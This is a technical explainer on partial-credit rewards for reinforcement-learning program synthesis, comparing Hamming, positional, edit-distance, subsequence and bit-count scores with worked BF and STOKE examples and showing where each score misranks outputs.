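# Partial credit by Hamming distance as a reward for program synthesis

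## What is partial credit for a program, and why is it used?

Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that meets a specification, usually a small set of inputs with their correct outputs. For example, given that [1, 2] should become [2, 1] and [4, 5, 6] should become [6, 5, 4], the system has to find a program that reverses lists. A system that learns by trial and error needs a score for each program it tries. The simplest is the exact-match reward (or binary reward), which is 1 if every tested output is correct and 0 otherwise. Partial credit is a reward between 0 and 1 for a program whose output is wrong but close to correct. A natural measure of closeness is Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. The Hamming distance between [6, 5, 5] and [6, 5, 4] is 1.

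Designers use partial credit because the exact-match reward is sparse. An untrained system gets zero for nearly every program it writes, and it cannot learn from rewards that are all zero.

Researchers worked on program synthesis long before they applied neural networks to it. *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis* (Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues, 2018) traces the field to 1969, when Waldinger and Lee used a theorem prover to build LISP programs from formal specifications. Writing a formal specification is often as hard as writing the program, so later researchers moved to input-output examples. FlashFill, a feature of Excel, is the best-known result.

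Many different programs can fit the same examples. Bunel and colleagues worked with Karel, a teaching language whose programs move an agent around a grid, and they show two programs that fit the same example. One repeats an action four times, and the other repeats it for as long as the current square has no marker. A network that learns by copying reference programs is penalized for writing the one that differs from the reference, even though both work. To avoid this problem, Bunel and colleagues switched to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its own attempts, and rewarded programs that worked. They then checked the resulting programs on held-out examples, since a program can fit the given examples and still fail on others.

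### How the learner uses the reward

The network writes a program one token at a time, where a token is a character, a keyword or some other small piece of text. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the problem and the tokens so far, and samples one. The product of the sampled tokens' probabilities is $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability of writing the whole program $y$ for problem $x$, where $\theta$ is the network's weights. This distribution over programs is called the policy. An unfinished program generally can't run, so the network receives the reward $R(x,y)$ only once, after the last token.

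The goal of training is to maximise the expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right]$$

The expectation runs over every program the policy could write, which is far too many to enumerate. The standard workaround is to sample $N$ programs and estimate the gradient, i.e. the direction in which to change the weights so that $J$ rises fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(R(x,y_i)-b\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

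The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the direction that makes program $y_i$ more likely, and the factor in front of it sets how far to move in that direction. The baseline $b$ reduces the noise in the estimate. In *Neural Program Synthesis with Priority Queue Training*, Abolafia, Norouzi and colleagues (2018) used a moving average of past rewards as the baseline.

Many recent systems for language models compare each program with its siblings instead. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the learner samples a group of $G$ answers to the same problem and replaces $R - b$ with a group-relative advantage:

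$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If four programs receive rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each failure gets an advantage of −0.58, and the success gets +1.73.

When every sampled program scores zero, the sample estimate of $J$ is also zero. If no program has ever scored, the moving average $b$ is zero too, and so is every term in the policy-gradient estimate. If $b$ still includes an earlier success, it is positive, and the update pushes the policy away from the programs it just tried without indicating where to go instead. The group-relative advantage becomes 0/0, but implementations add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the denominator, which gives $0/(0+\epsilon) = 0$. The derivation in *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) shows that the same happens for any constant reward, so a group in which every answer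 succeeds is just as useless for learning. Other terms in the training objective, such as the bonus for variety that Abolafia and colleagues added, can still change the weights, but they contain no information about the task.

The true gradient of $J$ isn't zero in this situation, as long as the policy gives some correct program a positive probability, but a sample provides a signal only if it contains a correct program. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, all $N$ attempts in a group fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used groups of 16 in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. At that size, a success rate of 1% leaves 85% of groups without a signal, and a rate of 0.1% leaves 98%.

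This happens often in practice, even with capable models. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AuXSpec*, trained models with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters to write programs and formal specifications in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Among the groups of programs, 24% for the larger model and 33% for the smaller one contained no answer that earned full marks. For specifications, the shares were 37% and 47%. A correct but slow program did not earn full marks. A reward with intermediate levels still separated better from worse answers in 74% and 72% of the otherwise wasted program groups, and in 88% and 86% of the otherwise wasted specification groups.

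It is harder to say how much the wasted groups hurt. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between a model's performance and the share of problems on which all its attempts fail. This correlation isn't strong evidence of harm, because a weaker model will fail more problems whatever the cause of its weakness.

### BF, and a reward with nothing around it

The founding example of Hamming-style partial credit in program synthesis comes from Abolafia and colleagues, then at Google Brain. Their network wrote programs in BF (short for Brainfuck), a language with eight one-character commands. A BF program works on a tape of integer cells with a pointer to the current cell. `>` and `<` move the pointer, `+` and `-` change the current cell by one, `,` reads an input value into the cell, and `.` prints the cell. `[` and `]` enclose a loop that runs while the current cell is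 nonzero. In principle, a BF program can compute anything a computer can. The only possible syntax error is an unmatched bracket, and their interpreter could ignore even that. Almost any string of BF characters therefore runs, but it usually doesn't produce the correct output.

One program their system found for reversing a list is `,[>,]+[,<.]`. The first part reads values into successive cells until the input runs out, when `,` writes a 0 and the loop stops. The `+` makes that cell nonzero so that the second loop can start. The second loop steps left and prints one cell at a time, so it outputs the values in reverse order, followed by a 0 to mark the end.

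In the main experiments each program had 100 characters, so there were $8^{100}$, or about $10^{90}$, possible strings. Abolafia and colleagues considered a 0/1 reward and rejected it as "extremely sparse and non-smooth". They argued that the strings a few character edits away from one with reward 1 may all have reward 0. A search that changes programs a little at a time would then get no sign that it was one edit away from success. They concluded that learning needs a somewhat graded reward, though they reported no run under a 0/1 reward. The score they used compares the output with the correct list place by place and adds a fixed penalty for each missing or surplus place.

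In this set-up, correct programs form clusters rather than isolated points. The reversing program still works if its `+` is replaced with `-`, because any nonzero value starts the loop. Most of the characters in a 100-character program also do nothing, according to the paper, and many changes to them are harmless. An exact-match reward still gives zero to every program outside these clusters, whether it is one edit away or ninety.

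### Where the credit can go

A designer can give partial credit within a single output, across tests, or across the stages of running a program.

Credit within one output measures how close a wrong answer is to the right one, and Hamming distance is a direct way to measure this. Such credit is common in genetic programming, where programs evolve by mutation and selection under a "fitness" score. According to *Learning Fitness Functions for Machine Programming* (2019), one of the most frequently used fitness functions is the edit distance between outputs, the least number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. The same paper raises a serious objection, which is that a program with a single mistake can produce output that looks nothing like the target. For example, changing the `<` in the BF reversing program to `>` makes it print a single 0 for every input,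 so its output gives no sign that the program is one character from correct.

Credit across tests is the pass rate, the share of a problem's test cases that the program passes. It doesn't measure how wrong a failed output is. In recent work on language models, "partial credit" usually means the pass rate.

Credit across stages rewards a program for how far it gets before it fails. *CodeRL* (2022), an early system that treated a pretrained language model as the policy, assigned −1 to a program that doesn't compile, −0.6 to one that crashes, −0.3 to one that fails any test and +1 to one that passes them all. A program that fails one test out of a hundred therefore gets the same −0.3 as one that fails all hundred. *RLPF* (2026) grades failures in a similar way: −0.05 if the answer contains no program, 0 if the program doesn't compile, 0.05 if it doesn't run successfully and 0.10 if it runs but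 prints the wrong thing. The paper's stated reason is that most samples early in training would otherwise receive the same reward.

Stage credit is most useful where even the pass rate is nearly always zero. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) tested several open models on competition-style problems. DeepSeek-6.7B wrote valid Python for 83% of prompts but passed all tests on only 14%. For StarCoder2-7B the figures were 20% and 1.3%. About a quarter of the failures printed nothing. One typical program reads a number and doubles it but never prints the result. It needs only a small fix, but an exact-match reward or a pass rate gives it the same zero as meaningless text. The paper's score gives 0.2 for code that parses, 0.4 for code that runs, 0.6 for code that prints something, and $0.6 + 0.4\,k/T$ for code that passes $k$ of $T$ tests. It is still unclear whether this score helps, because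 the trial covered only 20 prompts per model, only one prompt had any passing test, and there was no comparison with a binary reward.

These forms of credit can be combined. Abolafia and colleagues scored each output list by its closeness to the correct one and summed the scores over the test cases. They also gave negative rewards to programs that ran for more than 5,000 steps and, when the interpreter required matching brackets, to programs with unmatched ones.

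### Pass rate is a Hamming score too

Li and colleagues write the result of running a program $y$ on $K$ tests as a list of verdicts $s(y) = (s_1, \dots, s_K)$, each 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. A perfect program has the verdict list $\mathbf{1} = (1, \dots, 1)$. The number of failed tests is the number of places where these two lists differ, which is their Hamming distance $d_H$. So

$$\text{pass rate} = 1 - \frac{d_H(s(y), \mathbf{1})}{K}$$

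and the exact-match reward is 1 when $d_H = 0$ and 0 otherwise. With verdicts 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, the distance is 2 and the pass rate 0.75.

Some genetic programming work defines fitness as Hamming distance. *Phenotype Search Trajectory Networks for Linear Genetic Programming* (2022) studies programs that take three true/false inputs and return one true/false output. There are eight possible inputs, so eight bits describe everything such a program does, and its fitness is the Hamming distance between those bits and the target's. If the target is the AND of all three inputs, the target string is 00000001. A program that always answers "false" produces 00000000, which is at distance 1 from the target and has a pass rate of 7/8. *Runtime Analysis of Cartesian Genetic Programming in Evolving Boolean Functions* (Dang, Kalkreuth and Opris, 2026) uses the same quantity, counting mismatched outputs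 over a set of training cases. Research on classification problems where each item carries several labels also has both a partial-credit measure and an all-or-nothing one. *A probabilistic methodology for multilabel classification* (2012) uses "Hamming loss" for the normalised distance between predicted and true labels, and "subset 0/1 loss" for the all-or-nothing version.

When each output is a single bit, a closeness score adds no information beyond the pass rate. With longer outputs, the two measures can differ greatly. For example, the list-reversing task could have three tests, with inputs [1, 2], [4, 5, 6] and [8, 3, 8]. The correct outputs contain eight values in total. The table shows scores for five programs, with missing values counted as wrong and stages based on Sijwali and Saha's ladder.

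| Program | Exact match | Values right (of 8) | Tests passed (of 3) | Stage score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doesn't parse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs, prints nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Prints the input unchanged | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Reverses, but the last value is one too high | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Reverses | 1 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

The program that prints its input unchanged passes a test only because [8, 3, 8] reads the same in both directions. Suppose the four wrong programs make up one GRPO group. Under exact match, all four advantages are zero, so the group doesn't change the policy. If the reward is the share of values right, the advantages in table order are −0.99, −0.99, +0.77 and +1.21, and the policy moves most strongly towards the program that almost reverses the list. If the reward is the pass rate, the advantages are −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 and −0.58. The policy then moves towards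 copying the input, and the nearly correct program is penalised as much as the one that doesn't parse.

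## How are lists of different lengths scored position by position?

Hamming distance applies only to sequences of equal length, but a partly correct program often prints too few or too many values. In the comparison of five list-reversing programs above, missing values counted as wrong. Under that rule alone, a program that printed the 8 correct values and then kept going would still score 8 out of 8, so a positional score has to penalize extra values as well as missing ones.

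Abolafia and colleagues give their version in an appendix. Let $Q$ be the program's output, with $l$ values, and $Q^*$ the correct output, with $l^*$ values. Let $B$ be the number of different values a cell can hold, which is 256 by default. The distance is

$$d(Q,Q^*) = \begin{cases} H(Q,\,Q^*_{1:l}) + B\,(l^*-l) & \text{if } l \le l^* \\ H(Q_{1:l^*},\,Q^*) + B\,(l-l^*) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

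where $Q^*_{1:l}$ means the first $l$ values of $Q^*$. The term $H$ compares the places that both lists have, and each missing or surplus place costs $B$. The score measures how much better the output is than no output at all:

$$S(Q,Q^*) = d(\emptyset,Q^*) - d(Q,Q^*)$$

The empty list $\emptyset$ is at distance $B\,l^*$ from the target. Printing nothing therefore scores 0, and the correct answer scores $B\,l^*$, the maximum.

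A slide by Abolafia and colleagues works through one case. The input is [1, 2, 3, 4, 0] and the target is its reverse, [4, 3, 2, 1, 0]. The program `,>,.<.` reads two values and prints them in the opposite order, so its output is [2, 1]. With $B = 256$,

$$d = |2-4| + |1-3| + 3 \times 256 = 772, \qquad S = 1280 - 772 = 508$$

This is 40% of the maximum, for a program that gets no place right.

### Why "Hamming" is a loose name

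Ordinary Hamming distance would add 1 for each of the two wrong values. On the slide, $H$ adds 2 for each, because it sums the sizes of the errors instead of counting them. Such a sum is usually called Manhattan distance. MiniZinc, a language for describing constraint problems, has separate functions for the two distances.

The difference matters when implementing the formula because the appendix doesn't write out $H$ for two individual values. If $H$ were a plain count of mismatches and the penalty for a missing position stayed at 256, a wrong value would earn 255 points and a right one 256, so the score would mostly measure the length of the output. A mismatch count only makes sense with a much smaller penalty for missing positions, such as 1. With a penalty of 1, the slide's program is at distance 5 from the target and scores 0, the same as a program that prints nothing.

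Abolafia and colleagues chose graded errors because BF can do arithmetic only by adding or subtracting 1. The size of an error then suggests how many `+` or `-` commands the program still needs. Their task of printing the word HELLO shows this well. With A coded as 1, B as 2 and so on, the target is [8, 5, 12, 12, 15], and their system found this solution:

`++++++++.---.+++++++..+++.`

Deleting the first `+` lowers every printed value by one, which gives [7, 4, 11, 11, 14]. All five values are wrong, so the program would get no credit under a mismatch count. The graded distance is only 5. Since $B$ is 27 for this task, the score is 130 out of 135, which is fair for a program that lacks one character.

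The argument is much weaker for most of the paper's other tasks. In 20 of the 26, the program mainly has to copy, move, repeat or drop input values. If a reversing program prints 1 where it should print 4, it probably needs to move the pointer, and adding three `+` commands would fix only that test. In such tasks, an output can be numerically close by accident. On the slide's test, the program `,.,.` prints the first two inputs without reversing them, with errors of 3 and 1, and also scores 508. The program `,[.,].` copies the whole input and scores 1,272 out of 1,280, or 99.4%. Its score is high because every number in the test is tiny compared with 256, and even five zeros would score 1,270.

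### What each printed value earns

The formula is easier to understand as a sum over places. Substituting $d$ into $S$ gives

$$S(Q,Q^*) = \sum_{i=1}^{\min(l,\,l^*)} \left(B - |q_i - q^*_i|\right) \; - \; B\,\max(0,\; l-l^*)$$

In the slide's example, the two printed values earn 254 points each, and the three missing ones earn nothing.

Two cell values can differ by at most $B-1$, so any value printed within the target's length earns at least 1 point, and even the worst possible value scores better than printing nothing at that position. Abolafia and colleagues describe the penalty for a missing position as the maximum distance between characters, but the penalty, $B$, is one more than that maximum. Two random bytes differ by about 85 on average, so a random byte earns about two thirds of the credit for a correct one.

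Each value past the end of the target subtracts 256 from the score, regardless of what it is. A program that prints the right answer followed by an equal number of extra values scores 0, the same as a program that prints nothing. If it prints still more, its score is negative, and the formula has no lower limit.

Together these payments determine when it is worth printing another value. Suppose that the target is long enough to include the next place in a share $p$ of the test cases, and that the value printed there would be off by $\delta$ on average. Printing it raises the total score if

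$$p\,(B-\delta) > (1-p)\,B, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p > \frac{B}{2B-\delta}$$

The threshold is one half for a correct value and about 60% for a random byte, where $\delta$ is about $B/3$. A program that does not yet detect the end of its input, and so always prints the same number of values, therefore does best with a length near the median target. With one test at each length from 1 to 5, a program whose values are right scores best if it prints three.

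More simply, $d$ pads the shorter list with blanks until the lengths match, counts the distance between a blank and any value as $B$, and adds up the distances place by place. So $d$ is symmetric, since it doesn't matter which list gets the blanks. Abolafia and colleagues call their distance "non-symmetric", but their formula gives 772 for [2, 1] against [4, 3, 2, 1, 0] in either order. They may have meant the score, which does depend on the order. If [2, 1] were the target and [4, 3, 2, 1, 0] the output, the score would be $512 - 772 = -260$ instead of 508.

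The padded version also satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that going from one list to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. It is therefore a distance in the mathematical sense, and only the correct list is at distance 0, so a program must print that list to get the maximum score on a test.

Padding always puts the blanks at the end, so a correct value in the wrong place earns no credit. The slide's output [2, 1] appears in the middle of the target, at the third and fourth places, but the score compares it with the first two values, 4 and 3. Edit distance would align the output with the matching values.

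### Other distances between two values

The absolute difference is awkward for BF in one respect. Cell values wrap around, so subtracting 1 from 0 gives $B-1$. With $B = 256$, the values 0 and 255 are one command apart, yet their absolute difference is 255, the largest possible. A modular distance takes the shorter way round the circle:

$$m(a,b) = \min\left(|a-b|,\; B-|a-b|\right)$$

This fits the argument about counting `+` and `-` commands better than the absolute difference does. The slide is compatible with both, because both give the same result for its errors of 2.

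Changing the distance function also changes the penalty for a wrong value relative to a missing one. Modular distance never exceeds 128 when $B$ is 256. If the penalty for a missing value stayed at 256, every printed value within the target's length would earn at least half credit, and a random byte would earn 75% on average. Lowering the penalty to 129 would again give the worst value 1 point.

For numbers without a fixed range, neither distance works well. An error of 2 is serious if the answer is 4 and trivial if it is 4 million. Simmons-Edler, Miltner and Seung (2018), in *Program Synthesis Through Reinforcement Learning Guided Tree Search*, faced this problem with programs in a subset of RISC-V assembly language that operates on floating-point numbers. They divided each error by the size of the correct value and averaged the results over all examples and variables. The programs in a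 given task work with a fixed set of variables, so the question of unequal lengths doesn't arise. With $N$ examples, $M$ variables, correct values $o_{jk}$ and actual values $s_{jk}$, the average relative error is

$$E = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\frac{|o_{jk}-s_{jk}|}{|o_{jk}|}$$

They then turned this error into a reward that also favours short programs. With the constants from their experiments, a program of $L$ lines receives

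$$r = \frac{100}{5E + L}$$

Very large errors push the reward towards 0, so one wildly wrong value can't produce a huge negative reward. But the formula also lets a shorter program make up for lower accuracy. An exact program of five lines receives $100/5 = 20$, and a program of four lines with an average error of 20% receives $100/(1+4) = 20$. Simmons-Edler and colleagues counted a problem as solved when a program's reward reached that of the reference program. As written, this test would also accept the inaccurate four-line program if the five-line program were the reference.

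Relative error is also undefined when the correct value is 0, so it couldn't score the last place of the slide's target without a special rule. If all values are positive, the error can't exceed 1 for an answer that is too low, but it has no upper limit for an answer that is too high.

The table compares the four distances for single values, with $B = 256$ for the modular one.

| Printed value | Correct value | Mismatch | Absolute | Modular | Relative |
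| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 | 200 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 200 | 1 | 200 | 56 | 1 |
| 255 | 0 | 1 | 255 | 1 | undefined |

The right choice depends on how the language produces values. If programs build numbers step by step, the absolute or modular distance gives some indication of how much work remains. If the values are labels, such as letter codes that a program only moves around, a mismatch count is safer because it gives no credit for a wrong letter that is nearby in the alphabet. The two approaches are equivalent when each value is a single bit. One of the BF tasks computes a logical function with $B = 2$, so its element distance is Hamming distance. A correct bit earns 2 points, a wrong bit 1, and a missing bit 0.

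### Dividing by a length

A raw score of 508 is hard to interpret without knowing that the maximum is 1,280. Designers often want a score between 0 and 1, which they can get by dividing by a length. When the lists differ in length, the divisor can be the length of the shorter list (the shared length), the target, or the longer list.

Dividing by the shared length is a serious mistake. If the target is [4, 3, 2, 1, 0] and the program prints only [4], the one shared position matches, so the program scores 1/1 for a fifth of the answer. Printing more values could only lower the score or leave it unchanged, so the reward would also favor stopping early. The mistake is easy to make in Python, where the standard `zip` function pairs up two lists and silently stops at the end of the shorter one, so averaging over the pairs divides by the shared length.

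Dividing by the target's length fixes this problem but lets a program add surplus values without penalty. Dividing by the longer length penalises both errors. The Python library libmunin does this by default when it compares two lists. It counts the matches at the same index, divides by the longer length and subtracts the result from 1 to get a distance.

The first three scores below count exact matches and differ only in the divisor. The last divides the score of Abolafia and colleagues by its maximum, $B\,l^*$, with $B = 256$. The target is always [4, 3, 2, 1, 0].

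| Output | Matches ÷ shared length | Matches ÷ target length | Matches ÷ longer length | $S / (B\,l^*)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [ ] | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| [4] | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| [2, 1] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| [4, 3, 2, 1, 0] | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| [4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7] | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the last column, [2, 1] scores higher than [4], although [4] is a correct start and [2, 1] is wrong at both positions. Two near values score almost twice as much as one exact value when $B$ is large compared with the errors.

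The base $B$ is a hidden setting, because it determines both the range of the values and the penalty for a missing position. Abolafia and colleagues used 27 instead of 256 when they tuned their methods on list reversal, and 10 or 20 for several other tasks. They did this to reduce running time, since BF programs often have to count through all the values between some number and 0. A smaller base also makes errors in value count for more. On the slide's example, the program that copies its input unchanged gets 99.4% of the maximum with $B = 256$, but 94% with $B = 27$. The output [2, 1] falls from 40% to 37%.

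Normalisation also determines how much each test case counts. Abolafia and colleagues multiply the summed raw scores by a constant chosen to keep rewards roughly between −1 and 1. The constant can't change the ranking of programs unless the reward has another term, such as the bonus they add for short programs when program length may vary. It also doesn't change the balance between tests, so a test with a target of five values counts five times as much as a test with a target of one. For list reversal, they tried four ways of choosing test cases, and their system found solutions only with five fixed tests of lengths 1 to 5. Among these, the longest test carries a third of the total credit and the shortest a fifteenth. Dividing each score by its own maximum before averaging would give every test a fifth.

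That division fails if the correct output is the empty list, as it can be in a task such as deleting every 1 from a list. The maximum raw score is then 0, so a correct program's normalised score is 0/0. libmunin avoids the division by returning a distance of 1 for two empty lists, the same as for two lists with nothing in common. Used as a reward, that rule would give a correct answer no credit, so a designer has to add a separate case that gives it full credit.

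## What do edit distance and credit for misplaced values count as close?

If a program drops one value near the start of its output, every later value is in the wrong place, so a positional score counts a nearly correct output as mostly wrong. Edit distance avoids this by realigning the output with the expected list after a missing or extra value.

### Edit distance

The edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, between two lists is the least number of single-value insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. There are too many possible sequences of edits to try them all, but the answer for two lists follows from the answers for shorter ones. Let $D(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ values of the output $a$ and the first $j$ values of the target $b$. An empty list needs $j$ insertions to become a list of $j$ values, and a list of $i$ values needs $i$ deletions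 to become empty, so $D(0,j)=j$ and $D(i,0)=i$. In all other cases

$$D(i,j) = \min \begin{cases} D(i-1,\,j) + 1 & \text{delete } a_i \\ D(i,\,j-1) + 1 & \text{insert } b_j \\ D(i-1,\,j-1) + [a_i \ne b_j] & \text{keep or substitute} \end{cases}$$

where the bracket is 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they match.

The table applies this to the output [2, 1] and the target [4, 3, 2, 1, 0] from the slide by Abolafia and colleagues. Each row adds a value of the output, and each column adds a value of the target.

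| | (empty) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

In the row for 2, the cell under the target's 2 is a match, so it takes the number diagonally above and to the left, which is 2. The two 1s also match, so the next cell down the diagonal is 2 as well. The last cell holds the edit distance, 3, which counts the insertions of 4 and 3 at the front and 0 at the end.

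The distance is never more than the length of the longer list, so dividing it by that length and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score between 0 and 1. Here the score is $1 - 3/5 = 0.4$. The positional score was also about 40%, but only because 2 and 1 happen to be numerically near 4 and 3. Edit distance gives the credit for two exact values in the right order.

For lists of equal length, edit distance is never more than Hamming distance, since one list can always be turned into the other by substituting every mismatched value. But edit distance takes more work to compute. For two lists of 100 values, it needs a table of about 10,000 cells, while Hamming distance needs only 100 steps.

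### Longest common subsequence and the similarity ratio

The longest common subsequence, a closely related measure, is the longest series of values that appears in both lists in the same order, with gaps allowed. Its length $L$ comes from a similar table. If $a_i = b_j$, then $L(i,j) = L(i-1,j-1)+1$, and otherwise $L(i,j)$ is the larger of $L(i-1,j)$ and $L(i,j-1)$.

If substitutions aren't allowed, every value outside the common subsequence needs a deletion or an insertion. For lists of lengths $m$ and $n$, the distance is then $m+n-2L$. Dividing by $m+n$ and subtracting from 1 gives the similarity ratio:

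$$\text{ratio} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

For [2, 1] against the slide's target, $L=2$ and the ratio is $4/7$, or 0.57.

The raw length $L$ would be a bad reward. A program that prints all the values from 0 to 255 five times over would get full marks on any test that expects five bytes, because its output contains every possible list of five bytes as a subsequence. Its ratio is $10/1285$, less than 1%.

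"Normalised similarity" can refer to different formulas. RapidFuzz, a Python library for comparing strings, uses the ratio above in its `ratio` function, on a scale from 0 to 100. Its longest-common-subsequence measure instead divides by the length of the longer sequence, which would give [2, 1] a score of 0.4.

The ratio in Python's *difflib* is also twice the number of matches divided by the total length, but it counts matches differently. The function finds the longest unbroken run that the two sequences share, then repeats the search to the left and right of that run. The result can depend on the order of the arguments. Comparing "tide" with "diet" gives 0.25, and comparing "diet" with "tide" gives 0.5. The words share no run longer than one letter, so the function first matches the shared letter that comes earliest in the first word. When "tide" comes first, that letter is the t, and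 nothing follows the t in "diet" to match. When "diet" comes first, it is the d, and the e after it also matches. The longest common subsequence has two letters in either order, so a ratio based on it would be 0.5 both times.

By default, the *difflib* function also ignores any item whose repeats make up more than 1% of a sequence of at least 200 items. In a target of 200 zeros and ones, it would normally ignore both values, so a designer who uses the function as a reward should set `autojunk=False`.

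### A dropped value against a constant

The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two programs. Suppose the task is to copy the input, and one test has the target [10, 200, 30, 180, 90]. The BF program `,[.,]` solves this task. The program `,,[.,]` has an extra comma, so it overwrites the first value before printing it and outputs A = [200, 30, 180, 90]. Another program never reads its input and prints B = [128, 128, 128, 128, 128].

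With 256 possible cell values, the second program scores much higher than the first on the positional score of Abolafia and colleagues. Output A has errors of 190, 170, 150 and 90, plus 256 for the missing place, so its distance is 856 and its score is $1280-856=424$. Output B has errors of 118, 72, 98, 52 and 38, which total 378, so its score is 902. The value 128 is in the middle of the range, so it gets 75% of full credit on average against random bytes.

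Edit distance ranks them the other way round. A needs one insertion, and B needs five substitutions.

| Output | What is wrong | Positional score (of 1,280) | Edit distance | Similarity ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [200, 30, 180, 90] | First value missing | 424 | 1 | 0.89 |
| [200, 10, 30, 180, 90] | First two values swapped | 900 | 2 | 0.80 |
| [90, 180, 30, 200, 10] | Order reversed | 1,080 | 4 | 0.20 |
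| [128, 128, 128, 128, 128] | Same value throughout | 902 | 5 | 0 |
| [11, 201, 31, 181, 91] | Every value one too high | 1,275 | 5 | 0 |

A variant called Damerau-Levenshtein distance counts a swap of two neighbours as one edit, so it would rate the second output as highly as the first. *Inductive Program Synthesis Over Noisy Data* (2020) uses this variant to compare a program's output with recorded outputs that may contain errors.

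The last row shows that edit distance has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how large an error is. If the target is [100], the outputs [99] and [3] are both at distance 1, but their positional scores are 255 and 159 points out of 256. The BF program for HELLO that lacks one `+` prints five values, each too low by 1. Its output is at edit distance 5, the same as an empty output.

A designer can combine the two by giving each edit its own weight. For example, a substitution could add the difference between the two values, and an insertion or deletion could add 256. Output A is then at distance 256 and output B at 378, so A scores better, and [99] still scores better than [3]. This is the positional distance of Abolafia and colleagues, except that it uses the alignment with the smallest total instead of always lining the lists up from the start, so it can never exceed the positional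 distance.

### The right value in the wrong register

Edit distance gives credit for displaced values only if they stay in order. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2013) used a looser rule in STOKE, a system that searches for faster code that does the same thing as a short, loop-free piece of compiled machine code.

STOKE keeps one candidate program at a time. It makes a random change, such as replacing an instruction or swapping two of them, and compares the costs before and after. It always accepts a change that lowers the cost. If the cost rises by $\Delta$, it accepts the change with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta}$, where $\beta$ is 0.1, so a rise of 10 gets through 37% of the time and a rise of 50 less than 1% of the time. (The paper prints this rule with the ratio of the costs in place of their difference, but the difference follows from its own definitions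 and matches a later inequality.)

Proving that a candidate is equivalent to the original is slow. Schkufza and colleagues could run well under 100 such proofs per second, compared with almost 500,000 test cases. STOKE therefore runs candidates on tests, 32 by default, and keeps the proof for candidates that pass them all. For the rest, the cost of being wrong is

$$\text{eq}' = \sum_{t}\left(\text{reg}_t + \text{mem}_t + \text{err}_t\right), \qquad \text{reg}_t = \sum_{r \in \rho} \text{POP}\left(T_r \oplus R_r\right)$$

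Here $\rho$ is the set of registers whose final contents matter, and $T_r$ and $R_r$ are the values that the original and the candidate leave in register $r$. The operation $\oplus$ puts a 1 wherever two bit strings differ, and POP counts the 1s. The result is the Hamming distance between the two values in the strict sense. Registers have a fixed width, so the problem of unequal lengths doesn't arise. The term $\text{mem}_t$ does the same for memory, and $\text{err}_t$ adds 1 for each invalid memory access or floating-point exception and 2 for each read of undefined data.

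The full cost has a second term for speed. STOKE leaves it out in its synthesis phase, when it starts from random instructions and searches only for correct code.

The number of differing bits doesn't track numerical error. In eight bits, 127 and 128 differ in every bit, while 0 and 128 differ in one. Counting bits suits code that shifts and masks them, but it would suit BF poorly, because one BF command turns 127 into 128.

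Schkufza and colleagues found this cost too strict. A candidate may compute exactly the right value and leave it in the wrong register. The strict cost then depends on whatever the right register happens to contain. If that is an unrelated 64-bit number, about 32 of its bits will be wrong, as if the candidate had computed nothing useful. The improved cost looks through all registers of the same width and takes the best match:

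$$\text{reg}'_t = \sum_{r \in \rho}\; \min_{r'}\left(\text{POP}\left(T_r \oplus R_{r'}\right) + w_m\,[r \ne r']\right)$$

The penalty $w_m$ applies if the best match is in the wrong register. In the paper's example, the machine has four 4-bit registers, the program's answer belongs in `al`, and the penalty is 1.

| | `al` | `bl` | `cl` | `dl` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bits that differ from the correct answer | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
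| Penalty for the wrong register | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The strict cost checks only `al` and gives 4, the worst possible result. The improved cost takes the smallest total, 1, because the correct answer is in `dl`. Schkufza and colleagues set the penalty to 3 in their actual runs, which is light for a 64-bit register, though it would be harsh for a 4-bit one. The cost reaches 0 only when every answer is in its proper place, so a misplaced answer can't pass as correct.

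A search through many registers may find a good match by luck and give credit for it, but with 64-bit values this risk is small. If 16 registers held random bits, the closest would still differ from the answer in about 25 bits.

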